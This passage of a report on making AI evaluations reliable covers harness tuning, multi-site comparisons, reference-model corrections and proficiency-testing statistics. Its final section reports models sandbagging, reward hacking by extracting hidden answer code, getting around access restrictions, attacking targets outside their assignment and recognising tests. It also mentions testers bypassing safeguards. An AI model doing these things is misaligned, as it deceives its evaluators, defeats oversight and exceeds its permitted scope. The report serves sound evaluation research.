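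This protection makes the final score less precise. With 100 questions and a true score of 50%, the standard error is 5 points if evaluators use all the questions, but 10 points if they keep only 25 for the final score. The problem is worse for agents, because their tasks are expensive to create and run. In the Japanese part of the third joint test, each group had only about 25 tasks, so keeping a quarter of them for the final score would leave five to seven.

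The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. If evaluators have few tasks, they could tune the harness on a similar public set and keep the whole private set for the final test. The settings might then suit the private tasks less well, but tuning would not inflate the score.

### The case for identical settings

Identical settings make it easier to find out why two results differ. If two models run with the same tasks, tools, budget and grader, a difference in their scores beyond chance comes from the models or from how well each works with that set-up. If two sites test the same model with the same settings, such a difference points to a fault in how one of them ran the test. Fixed settings also prevent a tester from trying many harnesses and reporting only the one that gives the desired result.

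Fixed settings are especially useful for tracking progress over time. METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses for all the time-horizon estimates it reports together. OpenAI notes that when METR added tasks and moved its tests from the Vivaria software framework to Inspect, it announced the change and re-evaluated models on the new set-up. Without those new runs, readers could have mistaken a change in the test for progress by the models.

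British radiotherapy auditors could not repeat their old measurements after the calibration code changed in 1990. METR could rerun its old models because models, unlike 1980s accelerators, do not wear out. But METR changed the tasks and the software at the same time, so the new estimates alone would not be enough to tell which change had caused a shift. Separating the two effects would require another run with the old tasks in the new software.

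A shared harness may favour some models over others. OpenAI suggests Codex CLI, its own open-source program, as one option for comparing coding agents. It also asks outside evaluators to use Codex for at least a baseline run of OpenAI's models. That is reasonable for testing those models, since many people will use them through Codex. But Codex is less suitable as the only harness for comparing them with other developers' models, which may work better with different tools.

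Evaluators would compare models more fairly by running each one in a small set of harnesses from different developers and publishing every result. If model A did best in every harness, readers could be reasonably confident that it was better at those tasks. If the order changed between harnesses, any single ranking would be misleading.

### The case for adapting settings to each model

Safety evaluations are often meant to establish whether a skilled user could do something dangerous with a model. An attacker has no reason to use a standard harness and would look for whatever works best with that model. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, because the score then does not measure the capability the evaluators claim to have tested. This argument is hard to rebut when the question is about the worst that a model could enable. A shared harness that understates every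 model's capability by the same amount would still rank the models correctly, but it could place all of them below a danger threshold that they actually exceed.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. When the UK institute's specialists attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, they used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted their bypass pattern into the conversation and kept it there across turns. A fixed list of harmful requests would have tested only whether the model resisted simpler attacks.

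But tuning makes the result depend on the testers' effort. A developer's engineers know how their model behaves with different tools and prompts, while an outside evaluator may have had only a few days with it. If the developer gets 60% and the evaluator gets 45%, the difference in experience could explain the whole gap. OpenAI says it gives evaluators guidance on how to get the strongest performance from its models. This should bring evaluators' scores for those models closer to OpenAI's own, but it could also widen the difference between evaluators' scores for OpenAI's models and for models whose developers offer no such help.

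Tuning also has no clear stopping point. Evaluators can stop when further changes no longer improve the score, but a model that no longer improves with better prompts might still improve with better tools. OpenAI also warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

### Equal tuning effort and two scores for each model

One compromise is to limit testers' effort instead of fixing the settings. Each site could have the same staff hours, the same computing budget and the same number of configurations to try on the tuning tasks, say 20. It would then choose one configuration and run the final tasks once. Anyone reading a low score would at least know how hard the testers had tried.

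Equal effort can still produce unequal results, because a good engineer may find in an hour an improvement that another misses in a week. Automation could reduce this difference. The International Network notes that evaluators can use a language model to improve their prompts. If every site used the same prompt optimiser with the same number of tries, others could repeat the tuning. The optimiser might write better prompts for some models than for others, so evaluators would need to test it on several models before relying on it.

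Sites should also report a score with shared settings next to the tuned one. Here is an invented example for two models:

| | Shared settings | After equal tuning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 62% |
| Model B | 50% | 56% |

Model B outperforms model A with the shared settings, but model A does better after tuning. Suppose a developer must add stronger safeguards when a model solves 60% of the tasks. Model A would reach that threshold only after tuning, so a developer who relied on the shared result would miss the danger. The shared result would still be better for tracking progress from year to year.

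The two scores would also help to find the source of differences between sites, much as radiotherapy auditors go back to a simpler test when an end-to-end result is puzzling. If two sites both got about 40% for model A with shared settings but 62% and 48% after tuning, the difference probably arose in the tuning. If their scores already differed with shared settings, the sites should first look for a fault in the software, the provider or the grader.

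Reporting both scores roughly doubles the number of final runs, and testing every combination of settings would require many more. Five prompts, three token budgets, two harnesses and five attempts at each combination would make 150 runs per task. The International Network varied only selected settings in its third joint test. According to UK AISI, France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. If the decision depends on whether a model crosses a danger threshold, a larger token budget would usually be a better use of money than a fifth prompt wording.

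Neither adapted prompts nor a single fixed prompt works well for propensity tests. If evaluators adjust the prompt until a model lies or breaks a rule, they learn that it can do so, but not how often it would in normal use. A single fixed prompt is also unreliable, because a slight rewording might change the behaviour. OpenAI points out that a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to look for.

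A better approach for these tests is to give every model the same range of realistic conditions. *CreditAudit* (2026) does this for multiple-choice tests by running each model on the same questions under several ordinary system prompts, which are standing instructions such as "be concise" or "check the answer carefully". Because the questions are fixed, most of the variation in a model's score comes from the prompts. In a propensity test, evaluators could report both the average and the worst case. For example, a model might break a rule in 2% of runs overall but in 15% under one common instruction.

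## Testing the same model at several sites

Two sites can follow the same protocol and still get different scores for the same model, for example because one has a fault in its software or its staff read an instruction differently. The surest way to find such site effects is to have several sites test one fixed model, much as the organisations in the film pilot all measured the same dose. Government institutes have run three joint tests since November 2024, but only the first led to published results that readers can compare site by site.

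### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model whose weights anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, published their report as *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes wanted to compare their methods rather than learn anything new about the model, so they accepted public tests that leading models had almost mastered. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded the settings they chose.

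One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason before answering. Their results still differed by up to 6.5 percentage points:

| Institute | First result | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Standard deviation between sites | 3.4 points | 0.9 points |

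The institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's output and in how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the software misses the answer or the model runs out of tokens before giving it. Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test.

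The fall in the standard deviation is weak evidence by itself, because there were only three sites. If site results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could have been from about 1.8 to 21 points before the debugging, and from 0.5 to 5.5 points after it. The better evidence is that the institutes found specific faults and the gap closed when they fixed them.

The US and Singapore used the same eight worked examples, and their final results differ by 0.2 points. The UK's result is 1.6 points below the US result. A different choice of examples might explain this gap, but the institutes do not report testing this.

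This way of debugging also carries a risk, because the institutes knew one another's scores when they looked for faults. People tend to look hardest at the result that stands out and stop when the numbers agree. In the film pilot, by contrast, the host did not tell participants the dose. AI evaluators have no true score to hide, but each site could submit its result before seeing the others. Registering plans in advance, which the institutes discussed, would also help. Outsiders could see what the exercise achieved only because the institutes published Singapore's first result next to the corrected one.

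The second test, SQuAD 2.0, measures reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. Here the institutes wrote different prompts on purpose, to see how much this would change the score:

| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning before the answer | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
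| US | None | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one figure out of 100. Its standard deviation between sites was 4.7 points, larger than on GSM8K before the debugging, although this time nobody had made a mistake. The US institute had spent extra time improving its prompt. It also changed the reasoning and the instructions at the same time, so its result does not show which change raised the score.

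Debugging cannot remove a gap like this one, because each of the three scores correctly measures something slightly different. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggests reporting the range of scores across different ways of prompting. The range is more informative than an average of the three, which would describe a set-up that no site had used.

### The second joint test

The Network's next exercise, in early 2025, came close to measuring a site effect for safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. Australia then repeated the Mandarin Chinese tests, and Japan the Japanese ones. Both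 kept the same test settings but ran the models in a slightly different computing environment, to see whether this affected the results.

This was a good design for the purpose, but the published report does not put the repeated results next to Singapore's. It also gives little information about how much the scores vary by chance. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, judged the runs sufficiently consistent, and used a single run for the analysis. If the report had included the figures from those repeats, readers could have judged whether a gap between Singapore and Japan was larger than chance would produce.

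In the exercise, institutes supplied human annotators for the languages they knew, and the annotators had the final say on whether a response was acceptable. A lower score in French than in English could therefore mean that the model behaved worse in French or that the French annotators were stricter. One prompt asked how a rogue agent had learned to disable copyright protection. The model gave similar answers in both languages, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

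Annotators could partly separate the two causes by comparing the responses, which would not have been possible from the scores alone. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the model wrote.

### The cybersecurity part of the third test

In the third exercise, the UK, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran hacking tasks on two openly released models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F. They used 40 tasks from a difficult test called Cybench and 79 from an easier one called InterCode. The shared baseline was a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and access to a command line and Python. The institutes then divided the work, with each one varying different settings:

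| Setting | What the institutes tried | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high temperatures; Model F changed little |
| Token budget | 2.5 and 5 million, with smaller budgets simulated from the logs | Almost no gain beyond 1 million |
| Number of attempts | Up to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Prompt | Two alternatives that asked for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect |
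| Tools | Removing the Python tool or the command-line tools | No significant effect |

When a tool was missing, the agents worked around it, for example by running Python from the command line. This took far more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model F used about 120 times as many tokens on InterCode.

The choice of test affected the score more than any setting did. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the InterCode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks.

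The published accounts differ on which model did worse at higher temperatures. The online summary from Seah and colleagues and the list of key findings at the end of the full report both name Model F. But the detailed analyses in the report all identify Model E, whose average InterCode score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The table above follows those analyses because they include the data.

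Even this difference may not come from the models themselves. The protocol set the same temperature for both, but other settings limited which tokens Model F could choose. It could pick only from the 64 most likely ones, and from those that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had no such limits, so a high temperature gave it far more freedom to choose an unlikely token. Seah and colleagues suggest this as a reason for Model F's steadier results.

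The exercise has a similar problem as a test of site effects. The shared baseline was meant to keep the institutes' set-ups consistent, but the report doesn't break down the baseline results by institute. The best-fitting statistical model has terms for the tokens, tools, prompt and temperature, but none for the site. If one institute varied the temperature and another removed the tools, a difference between their computers could look like an effect of temperature or tools. Publishing each institute's baseline score would have been a simple way to check for this.

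### Separating the model from the site

Statisticians describe this problem by writing each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + site effect + interaction + error

The model effect is how much better or worse a model does than the average model across all sites. The site effect is how much higher or lower a site's scores are than the average site's. The interaction is any further difference specific to one model at one site, which can arise when the site's harness suits that model. The error is the chance variation between runs.

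In the third joint test, Model E led Model F on InterCode by 11 points with the baseline prompt, about 6 points with one alternative and 12 points with the other. Part of this variation is chance, but if sites used different prompts, there could be an interaction, with the size of a model's lead depending on where the test took place.

Now suppose developer A tests only its own model and gets 70%, while developer B tests only its own and gets 66%. The 4-point gap is the sum of the difference between the models, the difference between the sites, the interactions and the error. A's model could be 4 points better with no difference between the sites, or 4 points worse with A's site giving scores 8 points higher, and the results would be the same.

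Running more tasks would give a more precise figure for the gap, but the gap would still combine differences between the models with differences between the sites. To separate the two, at least one model has to be tested at both sites.

### Correcting scores with a reference model

A reference model is one fixed model that every site tests alongside its own. In this invented example, both developers add one:

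| | Own model | Reference model | Lead over the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Developer B | 66% | 52% | 14 points |

The reference model scored 8 points higher at A's site than at B's, which suggests that A's set-up produces higher scores. Subtracting each site's reference score removes this advantage. A's model leads by 4 points on the raw scores, but B's model leads by 4 points after the correction.

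But this reversal could easily be chance. If each run uses 500 independent tasks that the model either passes or fails, and *p* is the share that it passes, the standard error of one score is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 500)

This gives between 2.0 and 2.2 points for each of the four scores. The corrected difference uses all four, so their errors combine:

√(2.05² + 2.19² + 2.12² + 2.23²) ≈ 4.3 points

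B's corrected lead is smaller than its standard error, and the 95% range runs from B leading by about 12 points to A leading by about 4. The raw difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, so A's lead on the raw scores is not established either. The two models are too close to rank with this much data.

The correction removes a bias but adds the errors of two more runs. Here those errors come to about 3.1 points, so the correction makes the estimate more accurate only if the two sites differ by more than that. It would help with sites as far apart as Singapore and the US were before their debugging, when they differed by 6.5 points. After debugging they differed by 0.2 points, and with a gap that small the correction would only make the comparison noisier.

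### Using the same tasks and repeating them

An easy improvement is to use the same 500 tasks in all four runs. If the set contains many hard tasks, all four scores will be lower, and much of this effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The standard error of the corrected difference falls from 4.3 to about 3.0 points if the results on each task have a correlation of 0.5 between any two runs.

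Repeating each task reduces a different kind of error, which comes from luck in individual attempts. In the third joint test, Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. If the differences in difficulty between tasks were the same for every model and site, five attempts at each task would reduce the standard error in the example from 3.0 to about 1.4 points. A 4-point lead would then be almost three standard errors, which is fairly convincing. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because different tasks are hard for different models.

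The best mix of new tasks and repeated attempts depends on where the variation comes from. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also known as NIST AI 800-3, separate the two sources using results from 22 leading language models on three tests. For *n* questions with *k* attempts at each, the calculation is roughly:

variance of the score = (variance between questions ÷ *n*) + (variance within questions ÷ *nk*)

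More attempts reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One asks about simple tables of data and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. Adding questions would therefore improve the precision of the score more on the tables test, while repeating attempts would improve it more on the logic test.

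Keller and colleagues also distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when there is only weak evidence that they differ in generalised accuracy.

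Checking whether sites agree is easier than ranking models. Two sites can check whether they get the same result for a reference model by comparing its accuracy on a fixed set of tasks, even if those tasks don't represent hacking in general. A claim that one developer's model is better at hacking than another's requires tasks that do represent hacking in general, so it needs many more of them.

In the pilot, the UK reported a GSM8K score of 94.8% with an uncertainty of 0.6 points, and the US reported 96.4% with an uncertainty of 0.5. These uncertainties match those expected from a random sample of 1,319 questions, the size of the GSM8K test set. They are suitable for estimating how well the model solves school mathematics problems in general. But if both institutes used the same questions, they overstate the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores. The remaining gap of 1.6 points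 would then be more likely to be a real site effect than the published uncertainties suggest.

### When the correction is misleading

The correction assumes that a site raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. This assumption fails if there is an interaction between site and model. Suppose that B built its harness around its own model, and the reference model scored only 52% there because it could not use the tools properly. B's own model had no such problem, but the correction still compensates it for an 8-point disadvantage. A's 4-point lead on the raw scores would then be right and the corrected order wrong. The four scores in the table would be the same whether or not this had happened.

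Using several reference models from different developers would make such a mistake easier to notice. If they all scored about 8 points lower at B's site, a general site effect would probably be the reason. If one scored 15 points lower and another scored the same at both sites, no single correction would be fair. The best check is for each site to also test both developers' models, which would show whether each model scores higher at its own developer's site.

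A developer could also exploit the correction by making little effort to get the reference model working well, which would increase its own model's lead. In a test of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring, it could instead tune the harness more carefully for the reference model than for its own. Sites would therefore need to put the same effort into both models and publish the logs for both.

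A reference model that fails nearly every task at both sites cannot show that one site has better tools. The two models in the third joint test had this limitation on Cybench, where they solved only about one task in ten. A reference model that solves nearly every task has the same limitation. Llama scored about 96% on GSM8K, which left very little room for better testing at one site to raise its score.

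A reference model may also be too weak for a setting to affect its score, even if that setting matters for stronger models. Model F often stopped long before using up its token budget. Model E used up its tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but doubling the budget hardly improved its score. If either had served as the reference model, a site with 2.5 million tokens and one with 5 million would have looked the same. A stronger model might do much better with the larger budget, as in the UK institute's hacking test. The correction would then miss the site effect that mattered most for the developers' newest models.

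A reference model should therefore be about as capable as the models it helps to compare, which means replacing it every so often. Every site should test both the old and new reference models in at least one round. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a change in scores came from the sites or from the new reference model.

Subtracting the difference found with the reference model could correct another model's score by too much. Before it was debugged, Singapore's software scored the reference model at 89.9% instead of 96.2%, a loss of about 6.5% of the correct answers. If the fault lost the same share of any model's correct answers, a model that solved half of the problems would lose about 3 points, not 6.

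Many statisticians would use a generalised linear mixed model, the method that Keller and colleagues recommend for AI tests. For questions with right and wrong answers, it usually works with the logarithm of the odds of success instead of percentages, which accounts for going from 90% to 95% being harder than going from 50% to 55%. The method is "mixed" because it estimates some effects individually, such as the ability of each model, and treats others, such as the difficulty of each question, as random draws from a wider population. NIST's examples concern models and questions, but evaluators could add terms for the site and for the interaction between site and model.

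The choice of scale can change the order of two models:

| | Own model | Reference model | Lead in points | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer C | 95% | 90% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Developer D | 60% | 50% | 10 | 0.41 |

D's model has the larger lead in percentage points, but C's is ahead in log-odds because it fails half as often as the reference model, while D's fails only a fifth less often. The right scale depends on how the sites differ, so it cannot be determined from the scores alone. For instance, neither scale fits a fault that removes a fixed share of correct answers.

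### Scoring the sites

When a hospital's doses deviate, radiotherapy auditors look for the cause so that the hospital can correct it, rather than asking it to multiply its doses by the audit ratio forever. A reference model is probably most useful in the same way, for finding faulty test set-ups. Chemistry laboratories and many others already use such a system, called proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same item to every laboratory and scores the results.

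The design depends on what the organiser wants to know. Guthrie (2007), in *Interlaboratory Comparisons*, lists three main purposes: to measure the random variation across a population of laboratories, to find systematic differences among a fixed group of them, or to determine a property of the item being tested. In AI, a regulator could use an estimate of the variation across a population of sites to judge how far to trust a score from a site that had not taken part. Three sites are far too few for this, since even with ten the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. But three were enough for the pilot to find faults in particular sites' software.

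The international standard for the statistics is ISO 13528, *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (2022). Its best-known measure is the z score:

*z* = (site's result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation for proficiency assessment

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the item's value. The standard deviation for proficiency assessment describes how much results from competent laboratories should differ. By convention, a z score beyond 2 in either direction is a reason to investigate, and one of 3 or more calls for corrective action.

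If the organiser of the GSM8K comparison had set an assigned value of 96% and a standard deviation of 2 points in advance, Singapore's first result would have had a z score of about −3.1, which would have required action. The UK's z score would have been −0.6 and the US's 0.2. After the debugging, Singapore's would have been 0.1.

If the organiser instead calculates both values from the sites' own results, Singapore's z score is only −1.1, because the three first results have a mean of 93.7% and a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Singapore's outlying result pulls the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation. With *n* sites, no z score calculated this way can be further from zero than (*n* − 1) ÷ √*n*. For three sites the limit is about 1.15, so even an absurd result would pass. A z score can exceed 2 only with at least six sites, and 3 only with at least eleven.

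Robust statistics, which give less weight to outlying results, would reduce this problem, but they help little with only three sites. It is better to set the criterion beforehand, based on how the results will be used. ISO 13528 generally favours assigned values and criteria that do not depend on the participants' results. For example, if a developer must add safeguards when a model solves 60% of a set of tasks, the organiser could base the criterion on how large a site effect would be acceptable near that threshold.

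The standard also includes the zeta score, which tests whether a site is realistic about its own uncertainty:

ζ = (site's result − assigned value) ÷ √(site's uncertainty² + assigned value's uncertainty²)

If the US result served as the assigned value for GSM8K, the UK's zeta score would be −1.6 ÷ √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about −2.0. This borderline score suggests that the two institutes' results differ by slightly more than their stated uncertainties can explain. A site with a poor z score but a good zeta score has an imprecise measurement, but its stated uncertainty is large enough to account for the error. If the z score is good but the zeta score is poor, the result is close enough to the assigned value but the site's stated uncertainty is too small.

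One round is often not enough to identify a site effect. The basic model in ISO 13528 has no separate term for a laboratory's bias, because a lasting bias and a chance error can look the same in a single result. If a site's results are 2 points low in round after round, chance is an unlikely explanation. Radiotherapy auditors found some calibration errors this way.

The assigned value is the hardest part to carry over to AI, because nobody can say what score a reference model ought to get. Organisers could use the agreed result of a few expert sites, as ISO 13528 allows. This works if the experts make different mistakes, but not if they all use the same faulty tasks.

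The third joint test contained faults of this kind. The instructions for one InterCode task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. Another task required an internet file that a person could open in an ordinary browser but the agents could not reach from inside the test environment. Both models failed that task on every attempt. Sites that shared these faults would get similar results, and a site that fixed them would score higher and might have to explain its deviation.

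Organisers can check part of the set-up against a known value by replacing the model with a script that carries out the correct solution to each task. Every site should then score 100%. This check would have exposed the unreachable file, as well as a grader that rejected correct answers. It would not have caught the wrong file name in the instructions, because the script doesn't use them. To find that error, someone would still have to read the transcripts of failed attempts, including those from tasks where every site got the same result.

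## Models that recognise or exploit a test

Hospital staff know when they are treating a phantom, so they may check its position twice or plan a simpler treatment than a patient would need. The audit result may then look better than the hospital's ordinary work. The accelerator's beam is the same whether or not someone is measuring it, so knowledge of the audit can affect the dose only through what the staff do. In an AI evaluation, the model under test may itself notice the test and behave differently.

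### How recognition and cheating change a score

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It does no harm if the model behaves as it otherwise would. Reward hacking means gaining credit through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key instead of solving the task. How awareness, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) affect a score depends on what the evaluators want to measure:

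| | Capability test | Propensity test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Little effect if the model still does its best | Behaviour may look better than in real use, or worse if the model thinks nothing is real |
| Sandbagging | Score too low, so the model looks less dangerous | Evidence that the model deceives its testers |
| Reward hacking | Score too high, unless reviewers find the shortcut | Evidence that the model breaks rules to succeed |

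OpenAI also uses a broader term, "metagaming", for a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. In its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, OpenAI suggests treating tests where this happens much like contaminated ones. The damage depends on the test, since reasoning about hidden checks on its code could spoil a test of a model's programming ability but hardly matters in a test of whether it can write in capital letters.

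### Correct answers from a suspicious model

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it a reason to answer badly. According to OpenAI's report on the model, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of the questions correctly in one task where it had an incentive to score below 50%. On two other sets of questions, it scored 100% both with and without an incentive to fail.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag in any of these tests. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5, from August 2025, had underperformed to avoid losing capabilities.

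But GPT-5.5's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples with the incentive and 0% of those without it. Some samples explicitly described the exercise as a test of sandbagging or deception. The incentive seems to have revealed that the exercise was a test, but Apollo can't remove it because the test depends on giving the model a reason to underperform.

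The test awareness visible in GPT-5.5's reasoning does not by itself explain the good result. If each sample is one question, only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all of these came from the 48% of samples with no clear signs of awareness, the model still answered over 99% of those samples correctly. It could have suspected a test without writing this down, but the simpler explanation is that it had little tendency to sandbag in this situation.

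A model can also recognise that it is being tested but misunderstand the test's purpose. OpenAI reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. Such a mistake could raise or lower a score, so evaluators can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount.

### How cheating changed METR's estimates

METR states a model's time horizon in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the person doing that work to a new employee or freelancer who has the skills but does not know the project.

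METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR accounted for them.

The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon at 50% reliability in three ways:

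| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. Evaluators could close the shortcuts and rerun the tasks, but they would then have to retest older models on the repaired tasks to keep the results comparable.

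Re-scoring the logs under one of these rules would not remove differences between sites in how often the model cheated. METR says that rate may depend on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task.

The wording of instructions can change a test's result. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Two sites could therefore get rates of 12% and 0.4% for the same model because one wrote clearer instructions.

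### Why awareness rates differ between reports

Apollo has published awareness rates for several OpenAI models, and it tested GPT-5.5 alongside each of the two later ones:

| Model | Its awareness rate | Rate for GPT-5.5 in the same report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% | 27.7% |

The three figures for GPT-5.5 range from 22.1% to 43%, although they all come from Apollo. Apollo did not always test the same version of the model, and the tasks and reasoning effort may also have differed. In the direct comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of suspicion was less than half that of GPT-5.5, although its headline figure of 16% is only slightly lower than GPT-5.5's 22.1%.

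GPT-5.6 Sol showed less test awareness than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra showed more. Comparing each model with GPT-5.5 gives better evidence of a rise from Sol to Astra than comparing the raw figures of 16% and 41.1%, but it assumes that GPT-5.5 reacted similarly to both sets of tests.

How often a model seems aware that it is being tested also depends on the test. OpenAI reports that UK AISI looked at whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research and found signs of this awareness in 3.2% of samples in one test and 9% in another.

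Models from other developers also show awareness of being tested. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, assessed in May 2026, had the highest rate of such awareness Apollo had seen up to then. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness significantly more often than the company's earlier models. The model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it uses to process text, also seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest.

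The finding about internal representations matters because evaluators usually look for awareness by reading a model's written reasoning. A low rate of awareness in that reasoning can mean that the model is unaware of the test, or that it is aware but does not write this down. Apollo gave this warning about the 16% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning may also become less useful, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

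Evaluators should still read transcripts. Without them, METR would have credited GPT-5.4 with a time horizon twice as long. But transcripts are better evidence of cheating, which shows in the model's actions, than of awareness of being tested. Even when a model writes that it suspects a test, the reviewer has to judge whether the suspicion changed its behaviour. OpenAI uses another AI model for much of this reading and cautions that that model's judgements do not establish cause and effect.

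### Fixed tests and varied tests

A fixed AI test, like the head and neck phantom, gives every site the same task. But models may learn to recognise it, and developers may train towards it, even unintentionally.

Anthropic tested whether it could get Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model showed clear signs of knowing it was being tested in all three scenarios, so the company did not publish the full results. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the set contained "many similar variants of three core scenarios", which led Anthropic to expect the model to be aware even when it did not say so. Changing names and details is not enough to disguise a test if the model can recognise the basic plot. Withholding the results was reasonable, but it meant that readers could not compare the model with its predecessors.

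OpenAI partly avoided the second problem by writing some of its tests after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra. One checks whether an agent respects a restriction, such as a denied request for access. OpenAI reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have trained on that test, but its successor might, so an equally good result from the successor would be less convincing.

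Varied tests are harder for models to recognise, but their scores are less comparable. Suppose each site writes its own version of a task set, and their difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. Scores from two sites testing the same model would then differ with a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, from this cause alone. If each site averaged its results over 16 independent versions, the figure would fall to about 1.4 points, but someone would have to write all those versions.

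An easier solution is for an organiser to give every site the same unseen versions, then replace them before the next round. The sites could compare their results within each round. To compare results between rounds, they could run older models on both the old and new versions, as with a sealed test. But in a propensity test, an older model might recognise the old version as a test and not the new one. Its score would then change even if the two versions were otherwise equivalent. The organiser should therefore check how difficult each version is and how often several models recognise it as a test.

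### Realistic tasks and behaviour in use

Another approach is to build tests from real work. To prepare for the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's earlier sessions with AI models. It cut each conversation off at a certain point and had Astra write the next turn, while another AI model simulated the software tools' responses.

These replays were fairly realistic. An AI judge that OpenAI asked to pick out the real session from a pair chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where a perfect imitation would score 50%. Astra showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the replays and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Part of this gap could reflect differences between models, because several different models had produced the original sessions.

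OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's replays and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. With so few cases, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed signs of knowing it was being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so visible awareness does not explain Astra's better result.

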